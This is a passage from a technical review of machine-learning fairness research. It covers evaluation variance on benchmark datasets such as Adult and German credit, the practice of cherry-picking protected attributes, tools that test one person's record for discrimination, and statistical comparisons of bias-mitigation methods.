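They then divided the variance of the fairness measure into shares for each decision and each combination of decisions. How they split the data accounted for 37.5% of the variance by itself and another 31.3% in combination with the decision threshold. Leaving race or sex out of the inputs was not among the ten largest effects by itself, and its interaction with the type of model accounted for 0.6%. This agrees with the calculation for Adult, where other columns make up for the missing one.

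The second experiment kept the models and their predictions fixed and changed only the evaluation. It combined two ways of grouping race (white people against everyone else, or all groups separately), two ways of handling groups dropped from training, and seven choices of test population, such as only San Francisco or only US citizens. For 94.5% of the models, the 28 resulting scores spanned at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. One model with typical variation scored 0.64 under the standard evaluation and a perfect 0 under another.

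Much of the variation in those ranges is probably noise from tiny groups. The smallest racial group was about 0.01% of the data, and the two smallest together were 0.33%. When a group has only one person in the test set with the favourable label, its true positive rate can only be 0 or 1, and a measure that takes the largest difference between any two groups will often be close to 1. This could also explain why the splitting method mattered so much, since it affects which members of those groups end up in the test set. Simson and colleagues repeated the analysis with five seeds and got very similar results, so the overall pattern is stable, but an individual score could still depend on one or two people.

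The range on Adult would probably be narrower, because its smallest racial group has 406 people. Nobody seems to have published the same analysis for Adult or German credit, although a researcher with saved predictions could run the evaluation half without training anything. Simson and colleagues recommend publishing all the results and warn against using them to pick the fairest-looking combination.

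### Reporting only the convenient attribute

In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) examine what happens when someone chooses the protected attribute or fairness measure that gives the desired answer. They compare this with p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives the desired result, usually a statistically significant one. In a fairness test, a company may instead want to find no significant gap, while a critic may want to find one.

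Their simulation has 100 people, a classifier that is 75% accurate for everybody, and 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes per person that are unrelated to the predictions. If each attribute splits the people about evenly, the gap in error rate between the two groups has a standard error of 8.7 points. Around 50 attributes should then have a "significant" gap at the usual 5% level, and the largest gap should be about 30 points, so anyone could find a group that the classifier appears to mistreat.

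The usual remedy is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. Meding and Hagendorff apply it to a logistic regression on MEPS, the US medical spending data, with 134 yes-or-no attributes including race:

| Gap by race on MEPS | Estimate | Uncorrected 95% interval | Corrected for 134 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | −12.1 points | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to +9.3 |
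| Error rate | −6.4 points | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to +0.4 |
| Demographic parity | −8.4 points | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

After correction, only the demographic parity gap is still distinguishable from zero. The correction helps protect developers from false accusations, but it does not stop them from falsely reassuring the public. A company could widen every interval by adding a hundred irrelevant attributes to its audit, then report no significant gap by race. The estimated equal opportunity difference would still be −12.1 points, and the corrected interval includes gaps as large as −33. To support a claim of equality, the whole interval would have to lie within a small range that people had agreed to tolerate.

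Switching measures is harder to correct for, because two measures can disagree even with unlimited data, and adjusting for multiple comparisons can't determine which one matters. For the race attribute on MEPS, Meding and Hagendorff found that four of 12 measures indicated bias against white people and the other eight indicated bias against Black people.

They don't estimate how often anyone does this deliberately, and researchers' usual choices of attribute on Adult and German credit have more innocent explanations, such as toolkit defaults. The effect on readers can be the same either way. A paper that tests its method on Adult by race starts from a label gap of 10 points, and one that tests by sex starts from nearly 20. If a paper doesn't explain its choice, readers can't tell whether its authors tried the other attribute first.

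### Choosing the attribute beforehand

Meding and Hagendorff recommend choosing the protected attributes before looking at the data, based on hypotheses, principles and regulations, and labelling everything else as exploratory. Registering the plan with a journal in advance would let others check whether it was followed. Hirzel and Feffer, who publish ready-made definitions of the protected groups for Adult, German credit and 18 other datasets, advise users to consult the people affected when deciding on these definitions.

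Naming a few protected attributes before an audit makes real discrimination easier to detect and cherry-picking harder. An auditor who commits to race before auditing MEPS does not need to correct for the other 133 attributes, so the equal opportunity interval stays at −23.8 to −0.3. An auditor who names sex, race and age before auditing Adult needs to correct for three comparisons, which widens the intervals by about 22%, compared with 82% for 134 comparisons.

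The law protects people from unequal treatment by race whether or not the gap in a particular dataset is large. A bank therefore can't learn which customers it has a duty to protect by looking for the split with the most disparity, as Kamiran and Calders did.

The rule has limits on these two datasets. A statute that names race or age rarely specifies how to code race in a 1994 survey or where to set the age cut-off for loans from the 1970s. Early researchers even disagreed about whether to protect older or younger borrowers in German credit. Unless a plan fixes the grouping, the cut-off and which group includes 25-year-olds, researchers keep most of their freedom to choose.

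The legally relevant attribute may also be missing or unusable, as sex is in German credit. Using age instead because it is available is reasonable, provided the paper doesn't present the result as evidence about sex. On Adult, no decision follows from predicting a survey respondent's income, so there is no application whose rules could determine which attribute to use.

Both datasets have been public for decades, so committing to a protected attribute before running the analysis is a weaker safeguard than it would be with new data. Anyone who has read a few papers on Adult knows that its gap is larger by sex than by race, and a researcher could register a plan to test race because they expect a small gap. Reporting results for both sex and race, with a separate comparison of Black and white people, would be a better safeguard than a registered plan and can be done with the same predictions.

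Fixing the list of protected attributes too strictly would also hide problems that nobody expected. In Adult's training rows, Black women have a base rate of 5.8%, about half that of white women, and comparing by sex alone or race alone would not reveal this gap. Exploratory searches can find such groups, but researchers then need new data to confirm the finding. They can check a pattern found in Adult against ACSIncome, but for German credit there are no further loans from the same bank to check.

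## Tests that change only one person's protected attribute

Group measures compare women with men who may also differ from them in age, occupation and working hours. Software engineers often test one person's record at a time instead. They change the sex, race or age, leave everything else the same, and run the network again. If the decision changes, they count a failure, which they call an individual discriminatory instance.

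Let a stand for a record's protected attributes and x for the rest. The network D fails on the record (a, x) if there is another permitted value a′ such that

D(a′, x) ≠ D(a, x)

These tests don't use the true label, so a tester doesn't need to know the right decision. The record can be any combination of permitted values and doesn't have to belong to a real person, so a program can generate hundreds of thousands of test cases.

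A simple model shows where the failures are. Suppose its score is s(x) + βa, with a = 1 for men and 0 for women, and it predicts a high income when the score is above zero. If β is positive, changing the sex changes the decision exactly when

−β < s(x) ≤ 0

The failures lie in a band beside the decision boundary. However small β is, the model fails if even one permitted record lies inside the band. A neural network's boundary is curved and the band's width varies, but the best place to look for failures is still close to the boundary.

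### How ADF and EIDIG search

Trying every possible record is rarely practical. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) reports between 9.2 million and 4.13 × 10¹⁵ possible records in its datasets. *White-box fairness testing through adversarial sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a faster method, ADF, which uses the network's gradients. A gradient measures how strongly the output, or the loss, responds to a small change in each input.

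ADF begins with a global search for failures in different parts of the data:

1. It takes a starting record from the dataset and changes the protected attribute. If the decision changes, it stores the record as a failure and moves on to the next one.
2. Otherwise, it picks the altered copy whose output differs most from the original's and calculates the gradients for both.
3. Wherever the two gradients have the same sign, it moves that attribute by one unit in both records, in the direction that weakens the current decision.
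4. It pulls any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest limit, then checks again, for up to ten rounds.

The aim is to push the pair towards the boundary until one record crosses it and the other doesn't. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, work through an example from Adult, a man whose record consists of 13 codes:

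| Stage | Record, with sex in ninth place | Does changing sex change the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4, 0, 6, 6, 0, 1, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 40, 100 | No |
| After one global step | 4, 1, 6, 6, 0, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 41, 39 | Yes |
| After one local step | 4, 1, 6, 6, 0, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 40, 39 | Yes |

The global step changed five attributes. If the columns follow Adult's usual order, these are type of employer, occupation, family relationship, weekly hours and native country. The original country code, 100, meant the country was unknown, and ADF replaced it with 39, the last country on the list. The network therefore fails on an altered version of the man's survey record.

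The local search then looks for more failures around each one already found. It now tries to keep the two decisions as they are, so it favours attributes that hardly affect the output. If gᵢ and gᵢ′ are the two gradients for attribute i, ADF chooses that attribute with probability

pᵢ = [1 / (|gᵢ| + |gᵢ′|)] / Σⱼ [1 / (|gⱼ| + |gⱼ′|)]

ADF moves the chosen attribute one unit up or down at random and tests the new record. In the example, weekly hours had a 61% chance of being chosen, and reducing them from 41 to 40 produced a second failure. ADF makes 1,000 such attempts for each failure from the global search.

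Only exact duplicates drop out of the final count. The same man working 40 hours and 41 hours therefore counts as two distinct failures.

Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Efficient white-box fairness testing through gradient search*, introduced EIDIG, a faster successor to ADF that keeps its two phases. It uses the gradient of the output directly, which avoids calculating the loss. The global search carries over half of the accumulated gradient from earlier steps, and the local search updates the probabilities only every few attempts. The paper reports that EIDIG found 19% more failures than the previous best method, with a speedup of 121%. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MAFT*, averaged three runs of each tool and again found EIDIG faster than ADF, but the numbers of failures did not differ significantly. Their own tool estimates each gradient by adding one unit to an input and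 observing how the output changes, so it doesn't need access to the network's weights.

### Results on Adult and German credit

Zhang and colleagues tested ADF on fully connected networks with six layers. They used 1,000 starting records from Adult and 600 from German credit:

| Dataset and attribute | Failures after global search | Distinct records tested | Total failures | Failure rate among random records |
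|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 334 | 259,227 | 47,644 | 3.1% |
| Adult, race | 456 | 344,162 | 139,179 | 9.8% |
| Adult, age | 658 | 491,650 | 256,980 | 10.9% |
| German credit, recorded sex | 451 | 312,919 | 73,497 | 7.7% |
| German credit, age | 594 | 398,209 | 233,664 | 27.9% |

The last column is easier to interpret than the totals because it doesn't depend on how well the search finds failures. But it describes random combinations of permitted values, not a sample of the US population or the bank's borrowers.

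Even these rates are not comparable between attributes. The test can change a record's sex in only one way but its race in four, because Adult has five race categories, and a record fails if any of these changes alters the decision. If each change of race altered 3.1% of decisions, independently of the others, about 12% of records would fail. The higher rate for race is therefore not evidence that the network depends more on race than on sex.

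The German results have further problems. Zhang and colleagues report 100% accuracy for the network, almost certainly measured on its training records, since ordinary networks reach about 75% on new loans. The results by sex also depend on a code that doesn't separate men from women.

Zhang and colleagues report the failure counts without error bars, but they repeated their retraining experiment five times, adding 5% of the generated failures to the training data each time. On average, retraining cut the failure rate among random records from 3.1% to 1.7% for sex on Adult and from 27.9% to 12.1% for age on German credit.

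### How the count depends on the search

Quan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Global Search*, ran six tools on the same networks and averaged the results of ten runs. Their own tool, GRFT, uses a genetic algorithm for its global search, combining and mutating promising records, and makes random changes in its local search.

| Tool | Adult, sex | Adult, race | German credit, recorded sex | German credit, age |
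|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADF | 50,331 | 45,150 | 30,052 | 197,949 |
| EIDIG | 57,130 | 53,986 | 31,285 | 229,846 |
| NeuronFair | 22,366 | 37,366 | 136,119 | 217,692 |
| ExpGA | 2,831 | 33 | 0 | 19,232 |
| LIMI | 30,194 | 17,848 | 10,724 | 0 |
| GRFT | 222,461 | 400,136 | 269,214 | 497,263 |

Different tools found between 0 and 269,214 failures by recorded sex in the same network on German credit. Which attribute has more failures also depends on the tool. On Adult, ADF found slightly more failures by sex than by race, while GRFT found almost twice as many by race as by sex.

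The number of failures found also depends on how the same number of attempts is divided among starting points. With 100,000 local attempts in total, ADF found 17,694 failures when it made 1,000 attempts around each of 100 starting failures, and 27,525 when it made 200 around each of 500. EIDIG and NeuronFair also found over 50% more failures with the second split.

The gap between testing tools depends on whether they are given equal attempts or equal time. With equal attempts, Zhang and colleagues found 16 times as many failures by sex on Adult with ADF as with AEQUITAS, an older tool that relies on random sampling. Monjezi, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks*, instead gave each tool 15 minutes and averaged ten runs. ADF found 18,200 failures, AEQUITAS found 10,400, and their own tool, DICE, found 79,000.

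The repeated runs mostly measure randomness in the search. Quan and colleagues used one ordinary network per dataset, so their ten runs don't show how much the failure count changes when the network is retrained with a new seed, which might be a lot. With the same numbers of starting records and attempts, ADF found 139,179 failures by race on Zhang and colleagues' Adult network but 45,150 on Quan and colleagues', though different preprocessing could also explain the difference.

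Small changes to a finished network can also affect its test results. Quan and colleagues retrained networks to ignore changes in protected attributes, then stored them at lower numerical precision. The lower precision raised GRFT's counts three- to fourfold on German credit, but much less on Adult.

Zhang and colleagues defend large counts because a large and varied set of failures can show which parts of the input space are affected and supply data for retraining. These are good reasons to generate many examples, but the total doesn't measure how unfair a network is.

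Monjezi and colleagues rank failures by severity instead. They generate every combination of protected values for a person and group the versions whose scores are nearly equal. One of their two measures is the base-2 logarithm of the number of groups, so a person whose score never changes gets 0 bits. In an hour on Adult, their tool, DICE, generated 230,593 test cases, of which only six reached the maximum of 5.3 bits, few enough for a developer to examine by hand.

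### Trying to prove that no failure exists

A search that finds nothing may simply have looked in the wrong places. Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, therefore tried to settle the question with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. They gave it two copies of a network and four conditions:

- every input is within its permitted range
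- the unprotected inputs are the same in both copies
- the protected inputs differ
- the two final scores are on opposite sides of zero

Any solution is a failure. A proof that no solution exists certifies the network for every possible record, including records nobody has tested.

The problem is hard for the solver because each hidden unit outputs either zero or its weighted sum, and the solver has to check both cases. A network with n hidden units has up to 2ⁿ combinations, and the Adult network from the ADF work has 145 units. With 30 hours per network, the solver alone settled only one of the 25 networks.

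Fairify makes the problem smaller by dividing the possible inputs into regions, 16,000 for Adult and 201 for German credit in the main experiment. Within a region, it calculates the highest value that each unit's weighted sum could take:

upper bound = Σ (positive weight × highest input) + Σ (negative weight × lowest input) + b

If the bound is zero or less, the unit is always off in that region, and Fairify can delete it without changing any prediction. If the solver still has no answer after 100 seconds, Fairify also deletes units that stayed off in 1,000 simulated records and were probably inactive. Deleting these units can change predictions, so the proof then covers only the reduced network. Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying that network instead of the original.

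With 30 minutes per network, Fairify settled 19 of the 25, and all 19 had failures. Given an hour and smaller regions, it settled three more, which also had failures. The three still unsettled included the Adult and German credit networks from the ADF work. In the longer run on that Adult network, Fairify certified 15 regions and timed out on six. ADF had needed only minutes to find failures by race in a network of this design, so a search can be much more informative than a proof attempt when failures are common.

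Fairify did not certify any complete network. A single failing record anywhere in the input space is enough to deny certification, and a network that uses the protected attribute at all will usually have one, so this result does not show that failures are common.

A network can also have few failures because it hardly distinguishes between applicants. Fairify completed all 201 regions for two German credit networks. One had failures in 195 regions and the other in only two, but the second was 70.7% accurate, hardly better than approving everyone. In an extreme case reported by Quan and colleagues, a mitigation method produced a German credit network that gave every applicant the same output, and none of the six tools found a failure in it.

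Newer work combines proof with other kinds of test. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) also uses a solver to certify a network or find a failure, then measures how far the violation extends. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) starts from a given record and searches for other protected values that would change its label. If the starting records come from the dataset, the unprotected attributes in each failure belong to a real person. *FairLint-DL* builds on searches that use the network's internals, as ADF and EIDIG do, and shows developers the failures in their code editor early in development.

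### Records that describe impossible people

Changing only the sex of a married man in Adult produces a record of a woman whose relationship is still listed as "Husband". The training data contain almost no such records, so the network's prediction for this one is an extrapolation.

In *FairLay-ML*, Yu, Carreon and colleagues (2024) examined 100 test cases from Adult by hand. One was a Black male cleaner who worked 80 hours a week and was recorded as a husband. Changing only his sex turned a high-income prediction into a low one, but the prediction stayed high when they also changed "Husband" to "Wife".

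Overall, the simple test raised a false alarm in 20.4% of the harmless cases and missed 27.5% of the real failures. Those percentages fit 10 false alarms among 49 harmless cases and 14 misses among 51 real failures. The simple test would then report 47 failures, close to the corrected test's 51, but it would be wrong about 24 of the 100 people. The models were standard scikit-learn models, such as decision trees and logistic regression, so the error rates could be different for neural networks.

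After changing the sex in a record, a tester must decide what else to change to keep the record realistic. Yu and colleagues asked 17 students to build realistic counterparts of a man in the data. Some thought a separated person could still be recorded as a husband or wife, and the students disagreed about which other changes kept the two people similar. If a tester also adjusts occupation and working hours to typical values for women, the test no longer isolates the effect of sex.

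The search methods can also produce implausible people. ADF keeps each value within its permitted range but doesn't check whether the values make sense together. The Fairify paper's example of a failure is an 89-year-old who works 59 hours a week. Fairify's users can exclude this person by restricting the range of ages or hours, but ranges for single attributes can't exclude the combination of "female" and "husband".

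*Latent Imitator* (2023) presents LIMI, a method that tries to generate more natural records, ones that resemble the training data, by searching the internal space of a generative model. LIMI can miss failures. In Quan and colleagues' comparison, it found no failures by age on German credit, while four of the other tools each found at least 190,000 and the weakest of the others found 19,232.

Developers can also reply that a failure doesn't have to be typical to be useful. Biswas and Rajan quote a developer who said that a hundred examples of a severe problem would make it easier to persuade colleagues to fix it. This is convincing when the examples expose a dependence on sex that also affects real applicants, but colleagues could reasonably dismiss examples in which changing only the sex produced a woman recorded as a husband.

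### Why passing does not make group rates equal

A network automatically passes the test if the protected attribute is not among its inputs. But the gap between groups can remain because other columns act as substitutes for the attribute, as they did in Cooper and colleagues' forests.

The demographic parity difference splits into two parts that show why. Let D be 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, with a = 0 for women and a = 1 for men:

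gap = E[D(0, x) − D(1, x) | women] + { E[D(1, x) | women] − E[D(1, x) | men] }

The first part is the average effect of recording women as women instead of as men. The second is the gap that would remain if the network received "male" for everyone, which comes entirely from the other columns. Passing the test makes the first part zero and leaves the second unchanged.

A network that fails the test doesn't necessarily have a large gap either. Suppose that, out of 100 women, six would gain approval if recorded as men and four would lose it. The network fails the test for ten women, but the first part of the gap is only −2 percentage points. Quan and colleagues give this kind of cancellation as a reason to test individuals, since a group measure can miss a network that favours women in some situations and men in others.

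*Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* cites earlier work that found a correlation between the results of individual and group fairness tests. But *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) points out that tests on individuals typically report that failures exist without establishing whether a difference between groups is statistically significant.

A more informative figure would be the share of real test records whose decision changes, reported separately for each direction. It needs no search, and its standard error can be calculated in the usual way. If 3% of decisions changed, the standard error would be about 0.13 percentage points on Adult's official test file and 1 point on 300 German loans. On Adult, a tester would still have to decide how to handle people recorded as "Husband" or "Wife", because changing only their sex would contradict that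 label.

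## Comparisons of bias-mitigation methods across runs and datasets

Many papers use Adult and German credit to show that a new bias-mitigation method beats older ones. On Adult, it is usually easy to tell whether a method reduces the gap at all. Ranking the good methods is much harder because their order changes with the training settings, the dataset and the protected attribute. German credit is usually too small to tell the methods apart.

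### Three ways to reduce a gap

Mitigation methods can change the data before training, the training itself, or the finished model's predictions.

Reweighing changes how much each training record counts. A person in group a with label y gets the weight

w(a, y) = P(A = a) · P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y)

The weight is above 1 for combinations of group and label that are rarer than they would be if the two were independent. In Adult, a woman who earns more than $50,000 gets a weight of 2.2, and a man who does gets 0.79. With these weights, both sexes have the same base rate, and the network then trains as usual.

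Adversarial training uses two networks. One predicts the label, and the other, the adversary, tries to guess the protected attribute from the first one's output. The first network minimises

L = L_label − λ · L_adversary

so its loss falls when the adversary guesses badly. The setting λ controls how much this matters. Because both networks keep changing, neither has a fixed target, which makes the training hard to control.

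Group-specific thresholds change the cut-off for each group without changing the trained model. If 20% of women have a predicted probability above 0.3 and 20% of men have one above 0.6, using those two thresholds approves 20% of each group. Equalising both true and false positive rates usually also requires making some decisions at random. The method requires knowing each person's group when the decision is made, which *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) notes is often infeasible.

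Randomized decisions can also make results vary between runs. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) got different results from otherwise identical runs of the threshold tool in Fairlearn, a fairness toolkit. Narla had fixed the classifiers' seeds, but the tool also draws random numbers when it makes predictions. Fixing the tool's seed too made the runs repeatable, although a different seed would still change the decisions for some people.

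### What FFB found with neural networks

Han and colleagues built their benchmark, FFB, to compare methods that act during training. They ran 45,079 experiments with seven methods and a plain network on 14 datasets. They began by checking whether the plain network had a steady gap to reduce. These are its average absolute gaps in percentage points over ten runs, each with a new split and seed, with standard deviations:

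| | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 16.7 ± 0.7 | 7.9 ± 2.9 |
| Adult, race | 12.2 ± 0.7 | 8.8 ± 2.9 |
| German credit, recorded sex | 7.4 ± 4.4 | 2.7 ± 1.8 |
| German credit, age | 12.2 ± 6.0 | 8.3 ± 6.1 |
| ACSIncome, sex | 9.1 ± 0.3 | 1.8 ± 0.4 |
| ACSIncome, race | 9.8 ± 0.4 | 6.2 ± 0.5 |

The benchmark's race gap on Adult is larger than the 10-point gap between white and non-white people in the labels because the benchmark evidently includes only Black and white people. Its group ratio of 1 to 9.2 matches the 4,228 Black and 38,903 white people in the cleaned file.

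Han and colleagues recommend Adult for fairness tests and advise against German credit. The age row shows that a single run on German credit can establish little. Even if a method halved the average gap from 12 to 6 points, with the same spread, it would have a larger gap than the plain network about one time in four if each ran once on separate splits.

Among the seven methods, HSIC had the best overall balance of accuracy and fairness. It adds a penalty based on all pairs of people in a batch, which grows when people with similar predictions also tend to share the protected attribute. A simpler method, DiffDP, adds the difference between the groups' average predictions to the loss. With most methods, a stronger penalty produced a smaller gap between groups, but the results for adversarial debiasing showed no clear pattern.

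On tabular data, fairness measures also varied more during training than accuracy did. LAFTR, which trains an adversary on the network's internal representation of each person, had the steadiest fairness results. Han and colleagues got stable measures by cutting the learning rate tenfold every 50 steps and stopping training once the rate was very low. This makes sense if the last few batches cause much of the variation between seeds, because smaller updates limit their effect. But a fairness gap that stabilizes in one run could still stabilize at a different value in the next.

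### When the training settings change

HSIC's win came from one set of training settings per dataset, with the results for all the datasets pooled. Ganesh, Gohar and colleagues (2024), in *Different Horses for Different Courses*, reran the benchmark's code on seven tabular datasets and also varied the batch size, learning rate and network architecture. (The first author, Prakhar Ganesh, also led the retraining experiments on ACSIncome.)

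On Adult, no method was consistently best. HSIC did best under the original settings, but DiffDP and the prejudice remover, which penalises predictions that carry information about the protected attribute, matched or outperformed it under others. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the strong methods failed to converge. The two adversarial methods, which had not stood out before, had good fairness scores under these settings.

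HSIC also lost its lead on German credit and COMPAS. Ganesh, Gohar and colleagues attribute this to batch size, since HSIC estimates dependence from pairs of records within a batch. A batch of 1,024 Adult records has more than 500,000 pairs, while a batch of 32 German loans has 496, and only about six of the 32 borrowers are 25 or under. HSIC's overall win therefore partly reflects how many of the benchmark's datasets were large.

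They then searched over settings and seeds and kept each method's best runs, meaning those that no other run beat on both accuracy and fairness. HSIC, DiffDP and the prejudice remover all did very well on Adult, and all seven methods were competitive on German credit. They conclude that most methods perform comparably once tuned.

That is convincing for Adult but much less so for German credit. FFB's figures imply that even a plain network would come within two points of a zero age gap on German credit in roughly one run in 30. Unless the runs to keep were chosen using separate validation data, every method would have some excellent-looking results on that dataset, whether or not it worked.

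The methods did differ in how much they unsettled individual predictions. Ambiguity is the share of people who get different predictions from at least two models of similar accuracy:

| | Adult | German credit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 17% | 55% |
| HSIC | 28% | 55% |
| DiffDP | 30% | 57% |
| LAFTR | 32% | 59% |
| Prejudice remover | 34% | 60% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 47% | 87% |

On Adult, every mitigation method made a person's result depend more on which model evaluated them than a plain network did. Some of the increase may arise because mitigation methods have a strength setting to vary and plain networks don't, so mitigated models can differ in more ways. Even so, this dependence is far greater for adversarial debiasing than for the rest on both datasets, which fits the method's erratic results in FFB.

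Computing time does not justify reporting only one run. A run took at most two minutes on Adult and 40 seconds on German credit. Ten runs each of the seven methods and the plain network would take about two and a half hours on Adult and 46 minutes on German credit.

### Comparing methods on equal terms

A method can look better simply because it started from a better model. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, list this as one of two common errors in comparisons with group-specific thresholds. The other is comparing methods that enforce fairness to different degrees. Researchers usually set the thresholds to equalise error rates exactly, then compare the results with those of a method that keeps more accuracy by allowing error rates to differ between groups by a few percentage points.

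Their remedy is to "unprocess" the competing method's finished model by choosing the group thresholds that maximise accuracy, with no fairness requirement. This approximately recovers the underlying unconstrained model. They can then apply fairness thresholds to that model, allowing the same fairness gap as the competing method.

Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models on each of five census tasks, including ACSIncome, and compared up to four racial groups. They used 20 combinations of learning algorithm and mitigation method, with 50 random settings each, and some of the models were neural networks. On every task, they took the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy and adjusted its thresholds. The adjusted model was at least as accurate as every other model at every level of fairness.

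This is the strongest evidence for any single method, and a new method should have to outperform thresholds first. But the evidence comes from datasets with hundreds of thousands of people or more, where a model's scores can be close to the best possible. On German credit, a validation set of 200 loans contains about 38 borrowers aged 25 or under. If thresholds were set to approve equal shares of younger and older borrowers in that set, the true gap in approval rates would still have a standard error of about 8 percentage points, more than half the gap in the labels.

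Thresholds can also fail when they are set on the training records. Narla applied them to a random forest trained on Student Performance, a dataset of Portuguese school pupils. Setting the thresholds on the training records increased the gap between the sexes from 24 to 36 points, while setting them on held-out records reduced it to less than 1. The forest had fitted its training records perfectly, so its scores on them were a poor guide to its scores on new pupils. A large network trained on 700 German loans could easily have the same problem.

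### A worked example of paired runs

Running two methods on the same splits with the same seeds removes much of the noise from their comparison. Here are invented results for eight splits of German credit. Each figure is the number of percentage points by which the approval rate for younger borrowers is below the rate for older ones:

| | Gap on each of the eight splits | Average | Standard deviation |
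|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 7, 12, 7, 16, 12, 3, 9, 14 | 10 | 4.3 |
| Method B | 4, 11, 2, 15, 8, −1, 10, 7 | 7 | 5.2 |
| A minus B | 3, 1, 5, 1, 4, 4, −1, 7 | 3 | 2.6 |

If the two methods had run on separate splits, the standard error of the 3-point difference would be

√[(4.3² + 5.2²) / 8] = 2.4

and the difference could easily be due to chance. With paired runs, the standard error comes from the last row:

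2.6 / √8 = 0.9

Pairing helps because a split with an unusual set of younger borrowers shifts both methods' gaps in the same direction:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The 95% interval for the difference now runs from 0.9 to 5.1 points, and method B appears to win.

That interval is still too narrow, because the splits overlap. If ρ is the correlation between the differences on two splits and s is their standard deviation, the corrected standard error is

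s · √[1/K + ρ/(1 − ρ)]

A common approximation sets ρ to the share of the data used for testing, here 0.3. The standard error then rises to 1.9, and the interval runs from −1.5 to 7.5. Even thousands of splits would leave a margin of 3.3 points, so by this estimate experiments on German credit cannot confirm a three-point advantage.

Adult can detect much smaller differences. When two finished networks classify the same test file, only the people on whom they disagree affect the difference between their gaps. If they disagree on 4% of each sex, its standard error is at most

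√(0.04/5,400 + 0.04/10,880) = 0.0033

or a third of a percentage point. The official test file can therefore separate two networks whose demographic parity gaps differ by one point. To show that one training method is better than the other, a researcher would still need several seeds.

### Results on other datasets

Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, used FairGround, a collection of 44 tabular datasets, to test how far results carry over between datasets. Pairing the datasets with their protected attributes, alone or combined, gave 136 scenarios. They ran seven mitigation methods and an ordinary logistic regression five times each on every scenario, using five seeds and five splits, for a total of 5,440 models (136 × 8 × 5).

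Many of the methods changed the logistic regression's scores by 0.01 or less, and no method was consistently best. Zemel and colleagues' fair representations, adversarial debiasing and a constrained search by Agarwal and colleagues tended to rank well, but their ranks varied considerably across scenarios. Fair representations sometimes failed to produce a usable model, and adversarial debiasing often lowered accuracy a lot.

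Rankings exaggerate the instability. If several methods barely change the baseline, tiny differences decide their order, and those differences will change with the seed. FairGround's smallest dataset has only 118 records. Simson and colleagues call their results illustrative. They used logistic regression for the methods that act before or after training, so the results provide little evidence about neural networks. The results are still good evidence against choosing a method because it ranked first on one dataset.

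They also looked for properties of a dataset that predict how a method will perform. For equalized odds, which compares both true and false positive rates, one of the properties that influenced every method was how well the other columns predict the protected attribute. Adult is unusual because its "Husband" and "Wife" categories closely predict sex. A method that works well on Adult may have had to overcome a problem that most datasets don't have.

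Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, tested bias-mitigation methods on datasets including Adult and German credit after altering the training data. They removed up to 90% of the disadvantaged group's records with favourable or unfavourable labels, or switched up to 90% of its favourable labels, and left the test data unchanged. They repeated each condition five times with logistic regression and support vector machines. Many methods became much less fair or less accurate, and were often less fair than a plain logistic regression.

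Reweighing was among the few methods that stayed stable, probably because of how it calculates weights. If only a tenth of the high-earning women remain in the training data, each of them counts for roughly ten times as much. But the weights can't replace the information lost with the removed examples. In German credit, with age as the protected attribute, keeping only a tenth of the good loans to younger borrowers would leave about eight in the training set.

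### Differences between US states

ACSIncome lets researchers repeat the same task in 50 states. Ding and colleagues did this with gradient boosted trees and three mitigation methods. Fair representations cut the racial gap in approval rates by 10% in some states and hardly at all in others. Group thresholds lowered accuracy by less than one point in some states and by nearly five in others.

Models also transferred badly between states. When Ding and colleagues trained a model on data from one state and tested it on another, accuracy and fairness could each rise or fall, and thresholds that equalised approval rates in the first state often failed to do so in the second. Time had less effect. A model trained on 2014 data was slightly less accurate on 2018 data, but its fairness gap hardly changed, with or without mitigation.

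They also compared one national model with separate models for each state. The gap is the approval rate for white people minus the rate for Black people, in percentage points:

| | National model: accuracy, gap | State models: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 81.7%, 17.7 | 82.8%, 16.9 |
| Fair representations | 78.7%, 16.6 | 79.4%, 14.0 |
| Group thresholds | 79.2%, 0.3 | 80.2%, −0.6 |

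At the national level, fair representations reduced accuracy by three points and closed about one point of the gap. Thresholds reduced accuracy by two and a half points and closed nearly all of the gap. The margins of error are 0.3 points or less, so chance cannot explain this difference. Large advantages like this one do hold in different settings, since thresholds also did clearly better with the state models.

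### A European comparison

Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe*, looked for a replacement dataset. It had to be open, tabular, no more than 25 years old and about Europeans, with an outcome that is good or bad for the person. Using a search engine that covers more than 200 fairness datasets, they found only one that met all the criteria, Student Performance.

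They trained one mitigation method on Adult, COMPAS and the 649 pupils in the Portuguese-language part of Student Performance, and averaged the results over ten folds. They left out German credit because its sex column is unusable. The method has a setting that runs from 0, for no mitigation, to 1, for full demographic parity:

- On Adult by sex, the gaps were small even at 0 and shrank further with mitigation.
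- On COMPAS by sex, moderate settings made the gaps worse, and only high ones reduced them.
- On Student Performance by sex, there was almost no demographic parity gap to begin with, and mitigation never improved on it.
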